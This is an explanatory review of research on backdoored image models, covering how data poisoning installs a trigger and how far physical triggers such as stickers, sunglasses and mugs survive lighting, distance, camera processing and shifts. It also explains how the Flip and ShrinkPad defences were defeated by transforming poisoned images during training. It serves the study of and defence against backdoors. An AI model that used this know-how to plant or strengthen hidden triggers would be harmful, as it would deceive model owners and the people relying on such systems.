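# Reliability of backdoor triggers under real lighting, viewing angle and distance

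## From a physical object to the pixels a model sees

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In image recognition, the trigger is a pattern or object in the picture, such as a small square, a sticker or a pair of sunglasses. When the trigger is there, the model gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. Otherwise it labels pictures about as well as a model with no backdoor, so an owner who tests it on ordinary images finds nothing wrong. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration with a road-sign detector that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when a particular sticker was on them. They were concerned that many organisations pay someone else to train their models, or download trained ones, and cannot see what went into the training.

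In most early studies, researchers used software to add the trigger to image files. An attacker who wants to fool a camera at a door or on a car cannot do that and has to use a physical object as the trigger. The model then receives a photograph of that object, taken from some distance and angle in whatever light there is, which may or may not activate the backdoor.

### How poisoned images install a backdoor

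An image classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that turns a grid of pixel values into a label. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, often millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers depart from the labels on the training images. To install a backdoor, the attacker slips in poisoned images, which contain the trigger and carry the label the attacker wants, called the target class. Training then minimises a sum of two parts, which Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World*, write in essentially this form:

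$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'_j),\, y_t\big)$$

The first sum runs over $n$ clean images $x_i$ with their true labels $y_i$. The second runs over $m$ poisoned images $x'_j$, all labelled with the target class $y_t$. The poisoning rate, $m/(n+m)$, sets the balance between the two sums. When Gu and colleagues raised this rate in a test on handwritten digits, errors on images with the trigger fell and errors on clean images rose, though a rate of 10% was already enough for the backdoor to work.

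The formula contains no separate term for the trigger. Training lowers the second sum through any regularity the poisoned images share, and the trigger is usually the easiest to learn because everything else in those images varies. This also suggests why a backdoor can be fragile. The model learns to respond to the trigger as it looked in those $m$ images, and the loss does not train it to respond when the trigger looks different.

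Two measurements describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test images containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen result. A survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, defines them as

$$\text{CA} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(x) = y\big], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x;\tau)) = y_t\big],$$

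where $T(x;\tau)$ is the image $x$ after someone has applied the trigger $\tau$ to it. One detail can inflate the second figure. If the test includes images that already belong to the target class, the model scores a "success" on them just by being right. In a balanced test with ten classes, a backdoor that never worked could show an ASR of about 10%.

### A yellow note on a stop sign

Gu and colleagues attacked a detector that finds road signs in a picture and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They trained it on a public set of 8,612 images of American signs. To make the poisoned images, they pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign. Other versions used a picture of a bomb or a flower. The dataset recorded a box around each sign, which let them scale the square to fit. It did not record the sign's angle, so they could not tilt the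 square to match.

On test images with the same pasted square, the detector labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

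This was a real finding, because the poisoned images had contained only a digital square, yet the backdoor still responded to a photographed piece of paper. The 95% is the model's score for a single answer, not a success rate. Gu and colleagues offered the photograph as a check that their models reliably misclassify stop signs, but one photograph can't establish reliability.

The experiment used both stamped triggers, which software pastes into image files, and photographed triggers, which are real objects or printed patterns that reach the model through a camera.

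### The capture chain

Almost every step a photographed trigger goes through on its way to the model can alter it, whereas a stamped trigger arrives more or less as the attacker drew it.

The first step is to get a physical object, but some stamped triggers have no workable physical form. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) gives the example of noise spread across the whole image. A compact pattern can be printed, but the print will differ from the file. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) printed triggers on ordinary equipment and reported inconsistent colour saturation, jagged or blurred edges and small errors in size. Stickers also bend with the surface under them. Sunglasses and scarves don't need printing, but they have depth, so their outline changes as the wearer turns.

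Lighting also affects the pixels, because a camera records the light an object reflects. The colour of the lamp or the sky therefore mixes with the colour of the trigger. Shadow can darken part of the trigger, and glare can hide part of a glossy one. *TRAP* (2026) studies adversarial patches, which are patterns computed to mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. It attributes the failure of patches designed purely on a screen to the combination of printing, camera capture and illumination.

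A flat object of width $W$ that faces the camera at distance $Z$ appears about $fW/Z$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, set by the lens and sensor. Doubling the distance therefore halves the width. Turning the object away from the camera narrows its image and makes a square look like a trapezium, because one edge is now nearer than the other. Poor focus and movement blur the edges. In dim light the camera needs a longer exposure, which increases motion blur, or more amplification, which makes noise more visible.

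What comes off the sensor is not yet a picture. In most cameras each sensor cell records only one colour, and a processor computes the rest. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception*, lay out the conventional sequence:

| Processing step | What it does | What it can do to a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correction | Subtracts the sensor's dark offset and replaces defective pixels | Little, unless the trigger is only a few pixels wide |
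| Demosaicing | Estimates the missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours | Leaves false colours along fine edges |
| Denoising | Smooths random variation | Removes fine texture along with the noise |
| White balance and colour correction | Rescale and mix the colour channels | Shift the trigger's colours |
| Tone mapping and gamma correction | Compress the range of brightness | Change its contrast with the surroundings |
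| Sharpening | Strengthens edges | Adds halos |
| Compression, such as JPEG | Discards detail to save space | Blurs colour boundaries and adds blocky errors |

In the standard pipeline that *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) uses, tone mapping and colour correction are reversible and don't alter shapes, so most of the distortion comes from denoising and demosaicing, with some further loss from JPEG. Reversible changes can still affect a backdoor, because a recognition model normally has no step that undoes the colour shift. Automatic white balance may also depend on statistics of the whole picture, so the same sticker under the same lamp can come out one colour beside a red wall and another beside a grey one.

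Some of these effects are too faint for a person to notice but still reach the model. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. They trained simple classifiers to predict from those numbers how someone had processed the image. With encoders trained on pictures and text together, the classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy on JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing. Camera type also left a trace. For one version of CLIP, a widely used encoder of this kind, 70.0% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 53.1% for the least affected encoder in that comparison. These results show that capture conditions change how the model represents an image. The study did not test backdoors,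 so it leaves open whether the change is large enough to stop a trigger from working.

Finally, software crops the picture and resizes it to the fixed size the model requires. *Unlearnable Faces* (Oh, Park and Lee, 2026) describes how a face recognition program finds the face, aligns it, crops it and resizes it, for example to 112 pixels on a side. Resizing acts as a low-pass filter, so broad shapes survive and fine detail fades, with the cut-off at half the smaller of the two resolutions. The paper studies faint patterns that people add to their own photographs so that a face recogniser trained on them fails, but these patterns must survive the same steps as a trigger. After cropping and resizing, a pattern designed without accounting for these steps left the recogniser with 70.3% accuracy, compared with 71.1% on unprotected photographs. A pattern designed with the steps built in reduced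 accuracy to 2.3%.

Attack success can also depend on which face detector crops the image. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) reports that attack success fell by up to 78% when the recogniser used a different detector from the one the attack was designed for, because detectors crop different regions. Those attacks were adversarial examples, images altered to fool an untampered model, so the figure does not apply directly to backdoors.

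Cropping can greatly change a trigger's apparent size, meaning its width in the image the model receives. In a rough calculation, a note 7.6 cm wide on a stop sign 75 cm wide covers about 46 pixels when photographed from five metres by a camera with a focal length of 3,000 pixels and an image 4,000 pixels across. If the software shrinks the whole image to 224 pixels across, the note's apparent size is less than 3 pixels. If the software first crops to the sign and then resizes the crop to 224 pixels, the apparent size is about 23 pixels. At twenty metres, the apparent size after cropping and resizing is still about 23 pixels, but the note covered only about 11 pixels in the original image, and enlarging it does not restore the lost detail.

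The model's input step then converts pixel values to a standard numeric range. This conversion is normally the same for every image, so it adds no variation of its own.

### What the model learned and what it receives

Call the trigger as it looked in training $d$, and let $c$ stand for everything the capture chain does to it in one particular photograph. The model learned $d$ but receives $c(d)$. If $c$ were the same every time, this would be a small problem, because the poisoned images could include the same change. But $c$ varies from photo to photo, and it acts on the trigger and its surroundings together. The success rate of a photographed trigger is therefore an average over conditions:

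$$\text{ASR}_C = \Pr_{x,\; c \sim C}\big[f_\theta(c(x \oplus d)) = y_t\big]$$

Here $x \oplus d$ is a scene with the trigger in it, and $C$ is the mix of distances, angles, lights and cameras that the experimenter chooses for the test. This choice affects the ASR, even for the same model and object. Suppose a backdoor always activates at two metres and never at ten. The ASR is 80% if four in five photographs are taken at two metres and the rest at ten, but 20% if only one in five is taken at two metres.

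The trigger in the training images can also be of either kind, so there are four possible experiments. Published success rates often come from different ones.

| Trigger in training | Trigger in test | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stamped | Stamped | Whether the model learned the pattern, with no camera between trigger and model |
| Stamped | Photographed | Whether a backdoor learned from a digital pattern survives the capture chain |
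| Photographed | Photographed | Whether a backdoor learned from some photographs extends to others |
| Photographed | Stamped | Whether a backdoor learned from photographs responds to a pasted copy |

The 90.3% that Gu and colleagues measured belongs in the first row, and their Post-it photograph in the second. Results can differ greatly between the two rows. Liang and colleagues poisoned CLIP models with stamped triggers, then printed the triggers as stickers, put them on more than ten kinds of object, from fruit to laundry detergent, and photographed them with two phones at varying angles and distances. A plain patch trigger in the style of Gu and colleagues had an ASR of 97.00% when stamped and 17.86% when photographed. The camera may not account for all of that drop. Clean accuracy was 58.67% in the stamped test and 75.23% in the photographed one, so the two sets of pictures evidently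 differed in more than how the trigger was added.

Some studies don't fit a single row of the table. *DETOUR* (2026), on backdoors in object detectors, uses a real mug as the trigger. Its training images contain views of the mug captured from several angles and then inserted at different places and sizes. The mug's pixels came from a camera, but the mug and the scene around it did not share the same light, focus or exposure. Work with T-shirts is a clearer example of training on photographs of the trigger in a scene. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), two earlier studies poisoned the training set with many real photographs of people wearing the shirt, and added more from situations where the backdoor had performed poorly.

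A high rate in the third row also needs careful interpretation, because $c$ may hardly change between the training and test photographs if they were taken with the same phone, of the same people and in the same rooms.

### The Wenger face-recognition study

The study by Wenger and colleagues belongs mainly in that third row. It was released as a preprint in 2020 and appeared in 2021 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. It remains a common reference point because it used real objects on real people. The researchers photographed ten volunteers, six women and four men, indoors and outdoors against various backgrounds with a Samsung Galaxy phone. The collection has 3,205 photographs, 535 clean and 2,670 with a trigger. The preprint reports nine triggers: a white sticker, coloured dot stickers, a bandana, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos and three designs of clip-on earrings. The conference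 version reports seven objects.

Ten people were too few to realistically train a face recogniser from scratch, so in the preprint Wenger and colleagues took a network already trained on faces, replaced its last layer and retrained only the last two layers. In the conference version, they fine-tuned three standard network designs, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet. For each trigger in the preprint, they trained on 80% of the clean photographs plus enough trigger photographs to reach a poisoning rate of 30%, and tested on the remaining trigger photographs. They used each of the ten people in turn as the target class and reported the average ASR over the ten resulting models. In a further experiment, they added 65 public figures to the training data but poisoned only images of the original ten people.

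The researchers deliberately gave the attacker favourable conditions. They searched for training settings that suited each trigger and ran the first tests on sharp, well-lit, straight-on portraits. The results, above 95% for large objects on the face and around 70% for earrings, are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what an attacker should expect in the field.

Wenger and colleagues' tests of worse conditions are less physical than their paper's title suggests. They took 1,365 extra photographs with changes of light, clothing and accessories, but for the preprint's measurements of lighting, blur, compression and camera noise, they edited the original test photographs in Photoshop. Darkening a finished picture does not move the shadows across a face or add new glare to a pair of sunglasses.

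## How much a trigger can change before the backdoor stops responding

A camera can change a trigger's position, size, colour and sharpness all at once, so a photograph that fails to activate a backdoor rarely reveals which change was responsible. Researchers can separate the changes by going back to stamped triggers. They take a model that already has a backdoor, alter one property of the trigger by a known amount, stamp it onto test images and measure the ASR. If $\phi_s$ is a change of strength $s$, such as a rotation by $s$ degrees, the result is a curve:

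$$\text{ASR}(s) = \Pr_x\big[f_\theta(x \oplus \phi_s(d)) = y_t\big]$$

At $s=0$ the test trigger matches the training trigger exactly. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Lilith* that most published success rates are measured only at this point. They define the trigger generalization gap as the training trigger's ASR minus the average ASR of a set of variants. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls a backdoor's tolerance to small perturbations trigger robustness. Some tests change the trigger before stamping it onto the image, so only the trigger differs, while others change the whole image after stamping. The two methods can give quite different results.

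A backdoor can tolerate some change to its trigger because the model chooses a label from features, a list of numbers its layers compute from the picture, rather than by comparing the picture with a stored copy of the trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) describe the backdoor as a region in the space of features. Any picture whose features fall inside that region gets the target class, whatever its pixels look like. They found patterns visibly different from the original trigger that activated the same backdoor more than 90% of the time, even after defences had cut the original trigger's attack success rate to the level of random guessing. However, they found these patterns by optimisation guided by the model's internal features. Changes in viewing angle and lighting are not guided in this way, so the features of a tilted or dimmed trigger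 may or may not fall inside the region.

### Moving and darkening a small patch

In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) tested the trigger's position and appearance separately. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, and two standard convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34. Their trigger was a 3×3 square of black and grey pixels near the bottom-right corner. Their longer version of the paper, *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), gives the poisoning rate as 25%, which is high.

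The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% with the patch in its trained position and fell below 50% when the patch was moved by two or three pixels. Li and colleagues call this a small distance, and it is less than a tenth of the picture's width, but it is large compared with the patch. After a sideways move of two pixels, a 3×3 patch covers only a third of its old position, and after a move of three pixels it covers none of it.

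The trigger also appeared in only one position in the training data. Many training programs crop pictures at random, which shifts their contents by a few pixels, but Li and colleagues stamped the trigger after cropping, so it had the same coordinates in every poisoned image. An attacker who only supplies data cannot choose that order. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) notes that crops and flips normally come after stamping and may obscure the trigger. They would also produce some shifted copies of it for the model to train on, so the result from Li and colleagues probably overstates how fragile such an attacker's backdoor would be.

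*SFIBA* (2025) argues mathematically that a trigger stops working when it moves. The derivation uses a kernel classifier, in which each training image adds weight to its own label, and that weight falls exponentially with the image's squared pixel distance from the test image. A trigger in a new place doesn't bring the test image closer to poisoned images that have it in the old place, so the clean images outweigh them. This is a limited guide to real networks because pixel distance has no tolerance to shifts, while a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position and loses tolerance only to the extent that later layers use where the filters responded.

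To test appearance, Li and colleagues kept the patch in place and changed its grey pixels from their original value of 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. Darker values reduced the ASR sharply, while lighter values made no significant difference. The black pixels stayed at 0, so darkening the grey ones reduced the contrast within the patch and lightening them increased it, which may explain the different results. Li and colleagues concluded only that the backdoor is sensitive to the trigger's appearance, since appearance can change in too many ways for one experiment to describe.

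Other work suggests that a moderately weaker trigger can still be effective. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, questioned the common belief that backdoors work best when the training and test triggers match perfectly. In one example, a backdoor trained at full intensity had an ASR of 99.65% with a full-intensity test trigger and 91.62% at an intensity of 0.7. The weaker trigger was also much harder to detect. One detector's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An attacker might therefore accept some mismatch on purpose. However, *A4O* (2025) reports that, for three other kinds of trigger, the ASR dropped severely once the trigger became too faint.

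In the 2020 version, Li and colleagues also randomly varied the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation of the whole picture by up to 40% after stamping, and the patch's ASR on ResNet-34 stayed at 100%. Several differences between the tests may explain why the brightness result seems to contradict the darkening test. The patch was now black and white instead of black and grey, so darkening by 40% still left its light pixels at about 153. The surroundings also darkened along with the patch. Because the changes were random, many pictures became only slightly darker, or lighter.

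Random noise had no effect on the ASR either. At the strongest noise setting, accuracy on pictures without the trigger fell to 36.4%, while the patch's ASR remained at 100%. A high-contrast patch in a fixed place is evidently easier to recognise through noise than a small picture of a deer or a lorry. However, Li and colleagues do not report how many noisy pictures without the trigger were also classified as the target class. Nearly two thirds of those pictures were misclassified at the strongest setting, so noise alone may have produced some of the apparent successes.

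### Flipping or shrinking the input

If a backdoor depends on the trigger's exact position, a defender can disrupt it without knowing what the trigger looks like. Li and colleagues tried two changes to each test picture before the model received it. The first, Flip, mirrors the picture from left to right, which moves a patch from one bottom corner to the other. The second, ShrinkPad, shrinks the picture by a few pixels, then adds black borders of random width to restore its original size. This makes the trigger slightly smaller, blurs it and usually moves it.

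The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for three attacks. One used the solid patch, and another blended the same patch into the picture at 20% opacity. The third, the label-consistent attack, poisons only pictures that already belong to the target class and uses a symmetric trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* describes a version with a pattern in all four corners.

| Trigger | Network | Unchanged picture | Flip | ShrinkPad by 2 pixels | ShrinkPad by 4 pixels |
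|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid patch | VGG-19 | 100.0 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| Solid patch | ResNet-34 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| Blended patch | VGG-19 | 100.0 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| Blended patch | ResNet-34 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| Symmetric pattern | VGG-19 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
| Symmetric pattern | ResNet-34 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 24.2 | 4.8 |

The ShrinkPad figures for the solid patch are roughly what one would expect from a backdoor that works only at its trained position or very close to it. After shrinking by four pixels, the picture is 28 pixels wide and can sit in 25 positions within the 32-pixel frame, only one of which puts a corner patch back in its corner. After shrinking by two pixels, there are nine positions, again with one that does so. If every position is equally likely, a backdoor that responded only in the exact corner would succeed 4% of the time after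 the four-pixel shrink and 11% after the two-pixel shrink. The measured rates are 1.5–1.6% and 14.9–22.7%, respectively.

Flipping did not affect the symmetric pattern, because its mirror image has the same shape in the same places. ShrinkPad by four pixels still defeated it, because shrinking and padding move even a symmetric pattern relative to the frame. Tolerance also depends on the model, since after ShrinkPad by two pixels the same pattern kept an ASR of 67.1% on VGG-19 but only 24.2% on ResNet-34.

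These defences reduce clean accuracy only slightly. For the VGG-19 model with the solid-patch backdoor, it was 91.9% without a defence, 91.0% with Flip and 87.6% with ShrinkPad by four pixels. But the defences work only because the attacker had not prepared for them. Li and colleagues restored high attack success rates by transforming the poisoned images during training.

### A face recogniser with a larger trigger

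In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) studied a backdoor that tolerated more change to its trigger, in a published face recogniser that can identify 2,622 people. The team that built the backdoor had used an optimisation procedure to derive a square pattern from an ordinary recogniser, then retrained that recogniser on faces with the pattern.

Pasquini and Böhme stamped the square at 70% opacity onto one photograph of each of the 2,622 people. They altered the trigger before stamping it and left the face unchanged. With an unaltered trigger, the model gave the target identity for 89% of the photographs and the correct identity for 10%. Without a trigger, it was correct about 75% of the time. On a second set of 1,000 photographs of people the model had not learned to identify, the attack success rate began at nearly 100% and generally declined more slowly as the trigger was altered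 more.

| Change to the trigger | Effect on ASR in the face recogniser |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Falls as the angle grows |
| Shearing | Falls about equally in both directions |
| Resizing | Falls much more when the trigger shrinks than when it grows |
| Shifting | Peaks at the original position and at multiples of 8 pixels; rises for some shifts towards the centre |
| Brightness | Falls about equally when the trigger gets lighter or darker |
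| Contrast | Rises when contrast increases |
| Opacity | Rises when the trigger becomes more solid |
| Sharpness | Hardly changes |

The difference between shrinking and enlarging a trigger matters when it is photographed from far away. Shrinking the trigger discards detail and uncovers part of the face, while enlarging it keeps the detail and covers more of the face. Either the detail or the coverage could explain the asymmetry, and the experiment does not separate them.

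Lightening did not reduce the ASR in the test by Li and colleagues, but in Pasquini and Böhme's experiment it reduced the ASR as much as darkening did. Li and colleagues lightened only the grey pixels, which increased the contrast with the black ones. Pasquini and Böhme lightened the whole trigger, which washes out its pattern once the brightest pixels reach their maximum. Both results make sense if contrast within the trigger matters more than its overall brightness.

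Pasquini and Böhme suggest that the peaks at multiples of 8 pixels come from JPEG compression, which divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels. A trigger that moves by 8 pixels keeps its alignment with the blocks. But when they skipped the compression that normally followed stamping, the ASR changed by less than two percentage points at every shift they tried. Compression of the test picture can therefore explain only very small peaks, although compression during retraining may have influenced what the model learned. Another possible cause, which they did not test, is the network's structure. Convolutional networks commonly halve the resolution several times, and after three halvings each cell in the network's internal grid corresponds to a step of 8 pixels. Moving the trigger by 8 pixels then shifts its features by exactly one cell, while moving it by 4 changes the features themselves.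 Whatever the cause, an experimenter who tried shifts only in steps of 8 would overestimate the backdoor's tolerance.

A strongly altered trigger did not bring the ASR down to zero. In almost every test, nearly all of the model's answers were either the correct identity or the target identity, so when it got a face wrong it usually gave the target. The backdoor had biased the model towards the target identity even without the trigger, most strongly for photographs in which the face was too small to overlap the trigger's usual position. Without a trigger, the backdoored model gave the target identity for 32% of these photographs, compared with 3% and 6% in the two groups where the face did overlap that position. The original recogniser never gave the target identity, though it was also less accurate on small faces.

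The bias was worse in a second model, which Pasquini and Böhme used to check their findings on age recognition. Its ASR was below 85% with an unaltered trigger. It never fell below 40%, even with no trigger, so an ASR of 40% in this model is not evidence that the trigger still works.

The researchers set an attack success rate of 50% as the critical level and looked for the mildest version of each change that pushed the face recogniser below it. Every such change was visible, so they called the attack "somewhat robust". They concluded that misplacing or partly covering the trigger limits the attack most. A smaller test in which volunteers held up a printed trigger gave similar success rates. However, a visible change can still be ordinary in a photograph, such as a badge appearing tilted or at half the size.

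### Why one backdoor seems more fragile

The two triggers differ greatly in size. The patch used by Li and colleagues had nine pixels, less than 1% of the picture. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, list triggers covering 4%, 7% and 10% of the picture for what appears to be the method behind the face recogniser's backdoor. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the width Pasquini and Böhme give for their age-recognition test, squares covering 4% to 10% of the picture would be about 45 to 71 pixels wide. A three-pixel shift would move the small patch entirely off its old position, but would move such a square by at most 7% of its width. To match the shifts that Li and colleagues tested, relative to trigger size, the square would have to move about 30 to 71 pixels.

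Picture size matters for similar reasons. One pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture covers as much of the scene as a 7×7 block in a picture 224 pixels wide. Interpolation after a small rotation or resize can therefore change most of a 3×3 patch, but it mainly affects the edges of a large square.

The way the attackers chose the triggers may also contribute. Li and colleagues trained their networks with an arbitrary black-and-grey square, always in the same position. The attackers derived the face recogniser's trigger from the recogniser itself, so it probably activates features that the network had already learned for faces. Those features may also respond to altered versions of the trigger, because the network learned them from faces that vary in position and lighting.

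Neither study varies these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues trained more than 11,000 backdoored models, varying the poisoning rate and the trigger's size, position and colour, and found that size had more influence than poisoning rate. But they used the same trigger in training and testing, so their result concerns how easily a model learns a trigger and does not directly measure how much the trigger can change afterwards.

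*DETOUR* tested the effect of trigger size more directly. The researchers trained a detector with the trigger in the top-left corner of 640×640-pixel pictures, then tried the trigger at 169 positions within an 80×80-pixel area around that corner. The average ASR across these positions was 12.8% for a trigger 10 pixels wide and 51.3% for one 50 pixels wide. Larger triggers tolerated more displacement near the trained position but did almost no better farther away. Over the whole picture, the average ASR was between 3.6% and 4.4% for every size from 10 to 40 pixels.

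### Location in transformer models

Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and use self-attention to compute how each patch relates to all the others. A trigger in almost any patch can therefore affect the whole picture's label, which suggests that its position might matter less. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *PASTA*. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, how well a 3×3 trigger worked depended strongly on its location. In a vision transformer, a 16×16 trigger kept working when they moved it to neighbouring patches, and a stronger trigger worked over a wider area.

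The triggers were similar in relative size, about 9% of the image's width in the first case and 7% in the second. But the transformer had been pretrained on other images before the researchers added the backdoor, and its images were much larger, so self-attention may not account for the whole difference.

Object detectors are a harder case because they must locate objects as well as identify them. To compare with its own method, *DETOUR* tests a backdoor in the style of Gu and colleagues on the detector DETR. The backdoor was meant to make DETR label every object as a person, and the trigger patch was always in the top-left corner of the poisoned images. With a 50-pixel trigger in that corner, the attack success rate (ASR) was 85.23%. When the researchers moved the trigger across the image in 50-pixel steps, the ASR averaged 4.45% over all positions.

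The backdoor would produce that average if it worked at its full rate in seven or eight of the 144 positions and nowhere else. The true number may be lower, since ordinary detection errors can also label something as a person. In a different test near the trained corner, the averages were about 83% whether the steps were 2, 3 or 4 pixels. If this detector had strong peaks at multiples of 8, like those in the face recogniser, the averages should have differed, because steps of 4 land on multiples of 8 more often than steps of 3. For this detector, nearness to the trained position seems to matter more than exact alignment with a grid.

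The attacker's goal also made a large difference. For this type of backdoor, the average ASR across positions ranged from 4.45% to 58.25% over six goals, even though the ASR in the trained corner was at least 84% for all of them. The highest average was for a backdoor that makes the detector report non-existent objects with arbitrary labels. In the example pictures, these false objects appear around the trigger. Such a local effect may survive a change of position more easily than one that has to relabel objects elsewhere in the picture.

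Position is a particular problem for a photographed trigger when the model receives the whole scene, as a detector does, because an object such as a mug may be anywhere in the frame. The location results for detectors do not carry over directly to face recognition, where alignment and cropping keep a forehead sticker in nearly the same place in every image.

The detector's low average is also partly due to how the attacker trained it. When the researchers alternated between two trigger positions during training, the average success rate across the picture rose from 5.9% to between 17.4% and 47.43%, depending on the positions chosen, though the backdoor remained weak far from both. Their full method, which varied position, size and viewpoint, averaged 82.60% when the goal was to label everything as a person, close to the 84.72% it achieved with the trigger in the corner.

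## Distance, camera resolution, blur and compression

A trigger loses detail when it is far from the camera, out of focus or moving, or when the image is heavily compressed. The effect of distance is the easiest to predict because it follows from simple geometry. It is harder to establish how the loss of detail affects a backdoor, and much of the evidence comes from images shrunk or blurred in software.

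### How many pixels the trigger gets

A flat trigger of real width $W$ at distance $Z$ is $w = fW/Z$ pixels wide in the photograph, by the relation given earlier. For example, suppose a phone camera has a focal length $f$ of 2,880 pixels and takes photographs 4,032 pixels wide. A square sticker 6 cm wide is then 2,880 × 0.06 ÷ 1, or about 173, pixels wide at 1 m and about 35 pixels wide at 5 m.

The model rarely receives the photograph at that size. An object detector usually takes the whole frame, shrunk to about 640 pixels across. This divides every width by 6.3 and leaves the sticker about 27 pixels wide at 1 m and 5 pixels at 5 m.

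Face recognition software first crops the image to the face. If the crop covers 24 cm of the scene and the model's input is 224 pixels wide, a 6 cm sticker on the face fills a quarter of the crop, or 56 pixels, at every distance. Close to the camera, added distance doesn't blur the sticker, because the camera records more pixels across the face than the model can use. Beyond about 3 m, the crop spans fewer than 224 camera pixels and the software has to enlarge it, so the sticker becomes blurrier.

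The table gives calculated widths for the same sticker, in pixels.

| Distance | In the original photograph | After reducing the whole frame to 640 pixels | In a face crop resized to 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 173 | 27 | 56, reduced from 173 |
| 2 m | 86 | 14 | 56, reduced from 86 |
| 5 m | 35 | 5 | 56, enlarged from 35 |
| 10 m | 17 | 3 | 56, enlarged from 17 |
| 20 m | 9 | 1 | 56, enlarged from 9 |

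These numbers are slightly optimistic. Lens blur and demosaicing mean that 35 recorded pixels hold less detail than 35 pixels drawn by software.

A camera with more pixels does not help a whole-frame detector. Doubling the number of pixels across the sensor doubles both $f$ and the width of the frame, and the reduction to 640 pixels cancels the gain. The trigger's width in the reduced image depends on the share of the view it fills. At 5 m, the frame in this example covers 7 m of the scene, so a 6 cm sticker gets less than 1% of the 640 pixels, whatever the sensor's resolution. A longer lens, a larger trigger or a model with a larger input would put more pixels on the trigger.

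Face recognition benefits from a better sensor. If the same phone records video only 1,920 pixels wide through the same lens, the software starts to enlarge the face at 1.5 m instead of 3.1 m.

### Testing a detector at the wrong size

*DETOUR* tested triggers whose apparent size differs from their size in training. The experiment again used a DETR model trained with a 50-pixel trigger in the top-left corner, then stamped the trigger in the same corner at widths from 10 to 100 pixels.

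They stamped the trigger onto the picture in two ways. Replacement paints the trigger over the picture, much as a real object hides what is behind it. Superimposition adds the trigger's pixel values to the picture's, so both remain partly visible. The distances in the table are conversions that assume the trigger would be 50 pixels wide at 2 m.

| Trigger width in the test | Equivalent distance | ASR, replacement | ASR, superimposition |
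|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 10 m | Below 10% | About 20% |
| 50 pixels (as trained) | 2 m | 87% | 76% |
| 100 pixels | 1 m | About 70% | About 30% |

Both backdoors worked best at the trigger size they had learned. With replacement, the backdoor still responded fairly well to a trigger twice as wide, but nearly stopped responding to one a fifth as wide. This looks like the asymmetry that Pasquini and Böhme found in their face recogniser, but the two widths are not equally far from the learned one. A fair comparison would use 100 and 25 pixels, which are double and half the learned width.

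The figure of about 20% for the smallest superimposed trigger may not mean that the detector recognised the trigger. In a related test, the researchers found that superimposed triggers could bias the detector towards the target class, as with the face recogniser that Pasquini and Böhme studied. The biased detector labelled only 40% to 60% of ordinary objects correctly. Replacement is also the better model of a solid object. Abbasi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off in which blended triggers are harder to notice but often more fragile under strong physical changes.

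It is less clear why the 10-pixel trigger failed. The researchers suggest that a detector's repeated downsampling suppresses very small triggers. In its standard form, DETR reduces a picture 32-fold before its transformer layers, so a 10-pixel trigger covers less than a third of one cell's width in the resulting grid. But the detector was trained only with the trigger at 50 pixels, so the unfamiliar size may also explain the failure. Very small triggers can work in some settings. The networks that Li and colleagues trained responded every time to a patch three pixels wide, though in pictures only 32 pixels across.

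Resizing a trigger in software also differs from changing its distance from the camera. A camera that moves closer records new detail, whereas software that enlarges a 50-pixel trigger only spreads the existing detail over more pixels. When an object moves away, each camera pixel averages the light from a larger patch of it. Plain linear interpolation, which the researchers used, reads only neighbouring pixels and can skip much of the pattern in a fivefold reduction. The measured curve therefore indicates how sensitive the detector is to trigger size, but it is a poor predictor of success at a given distance.

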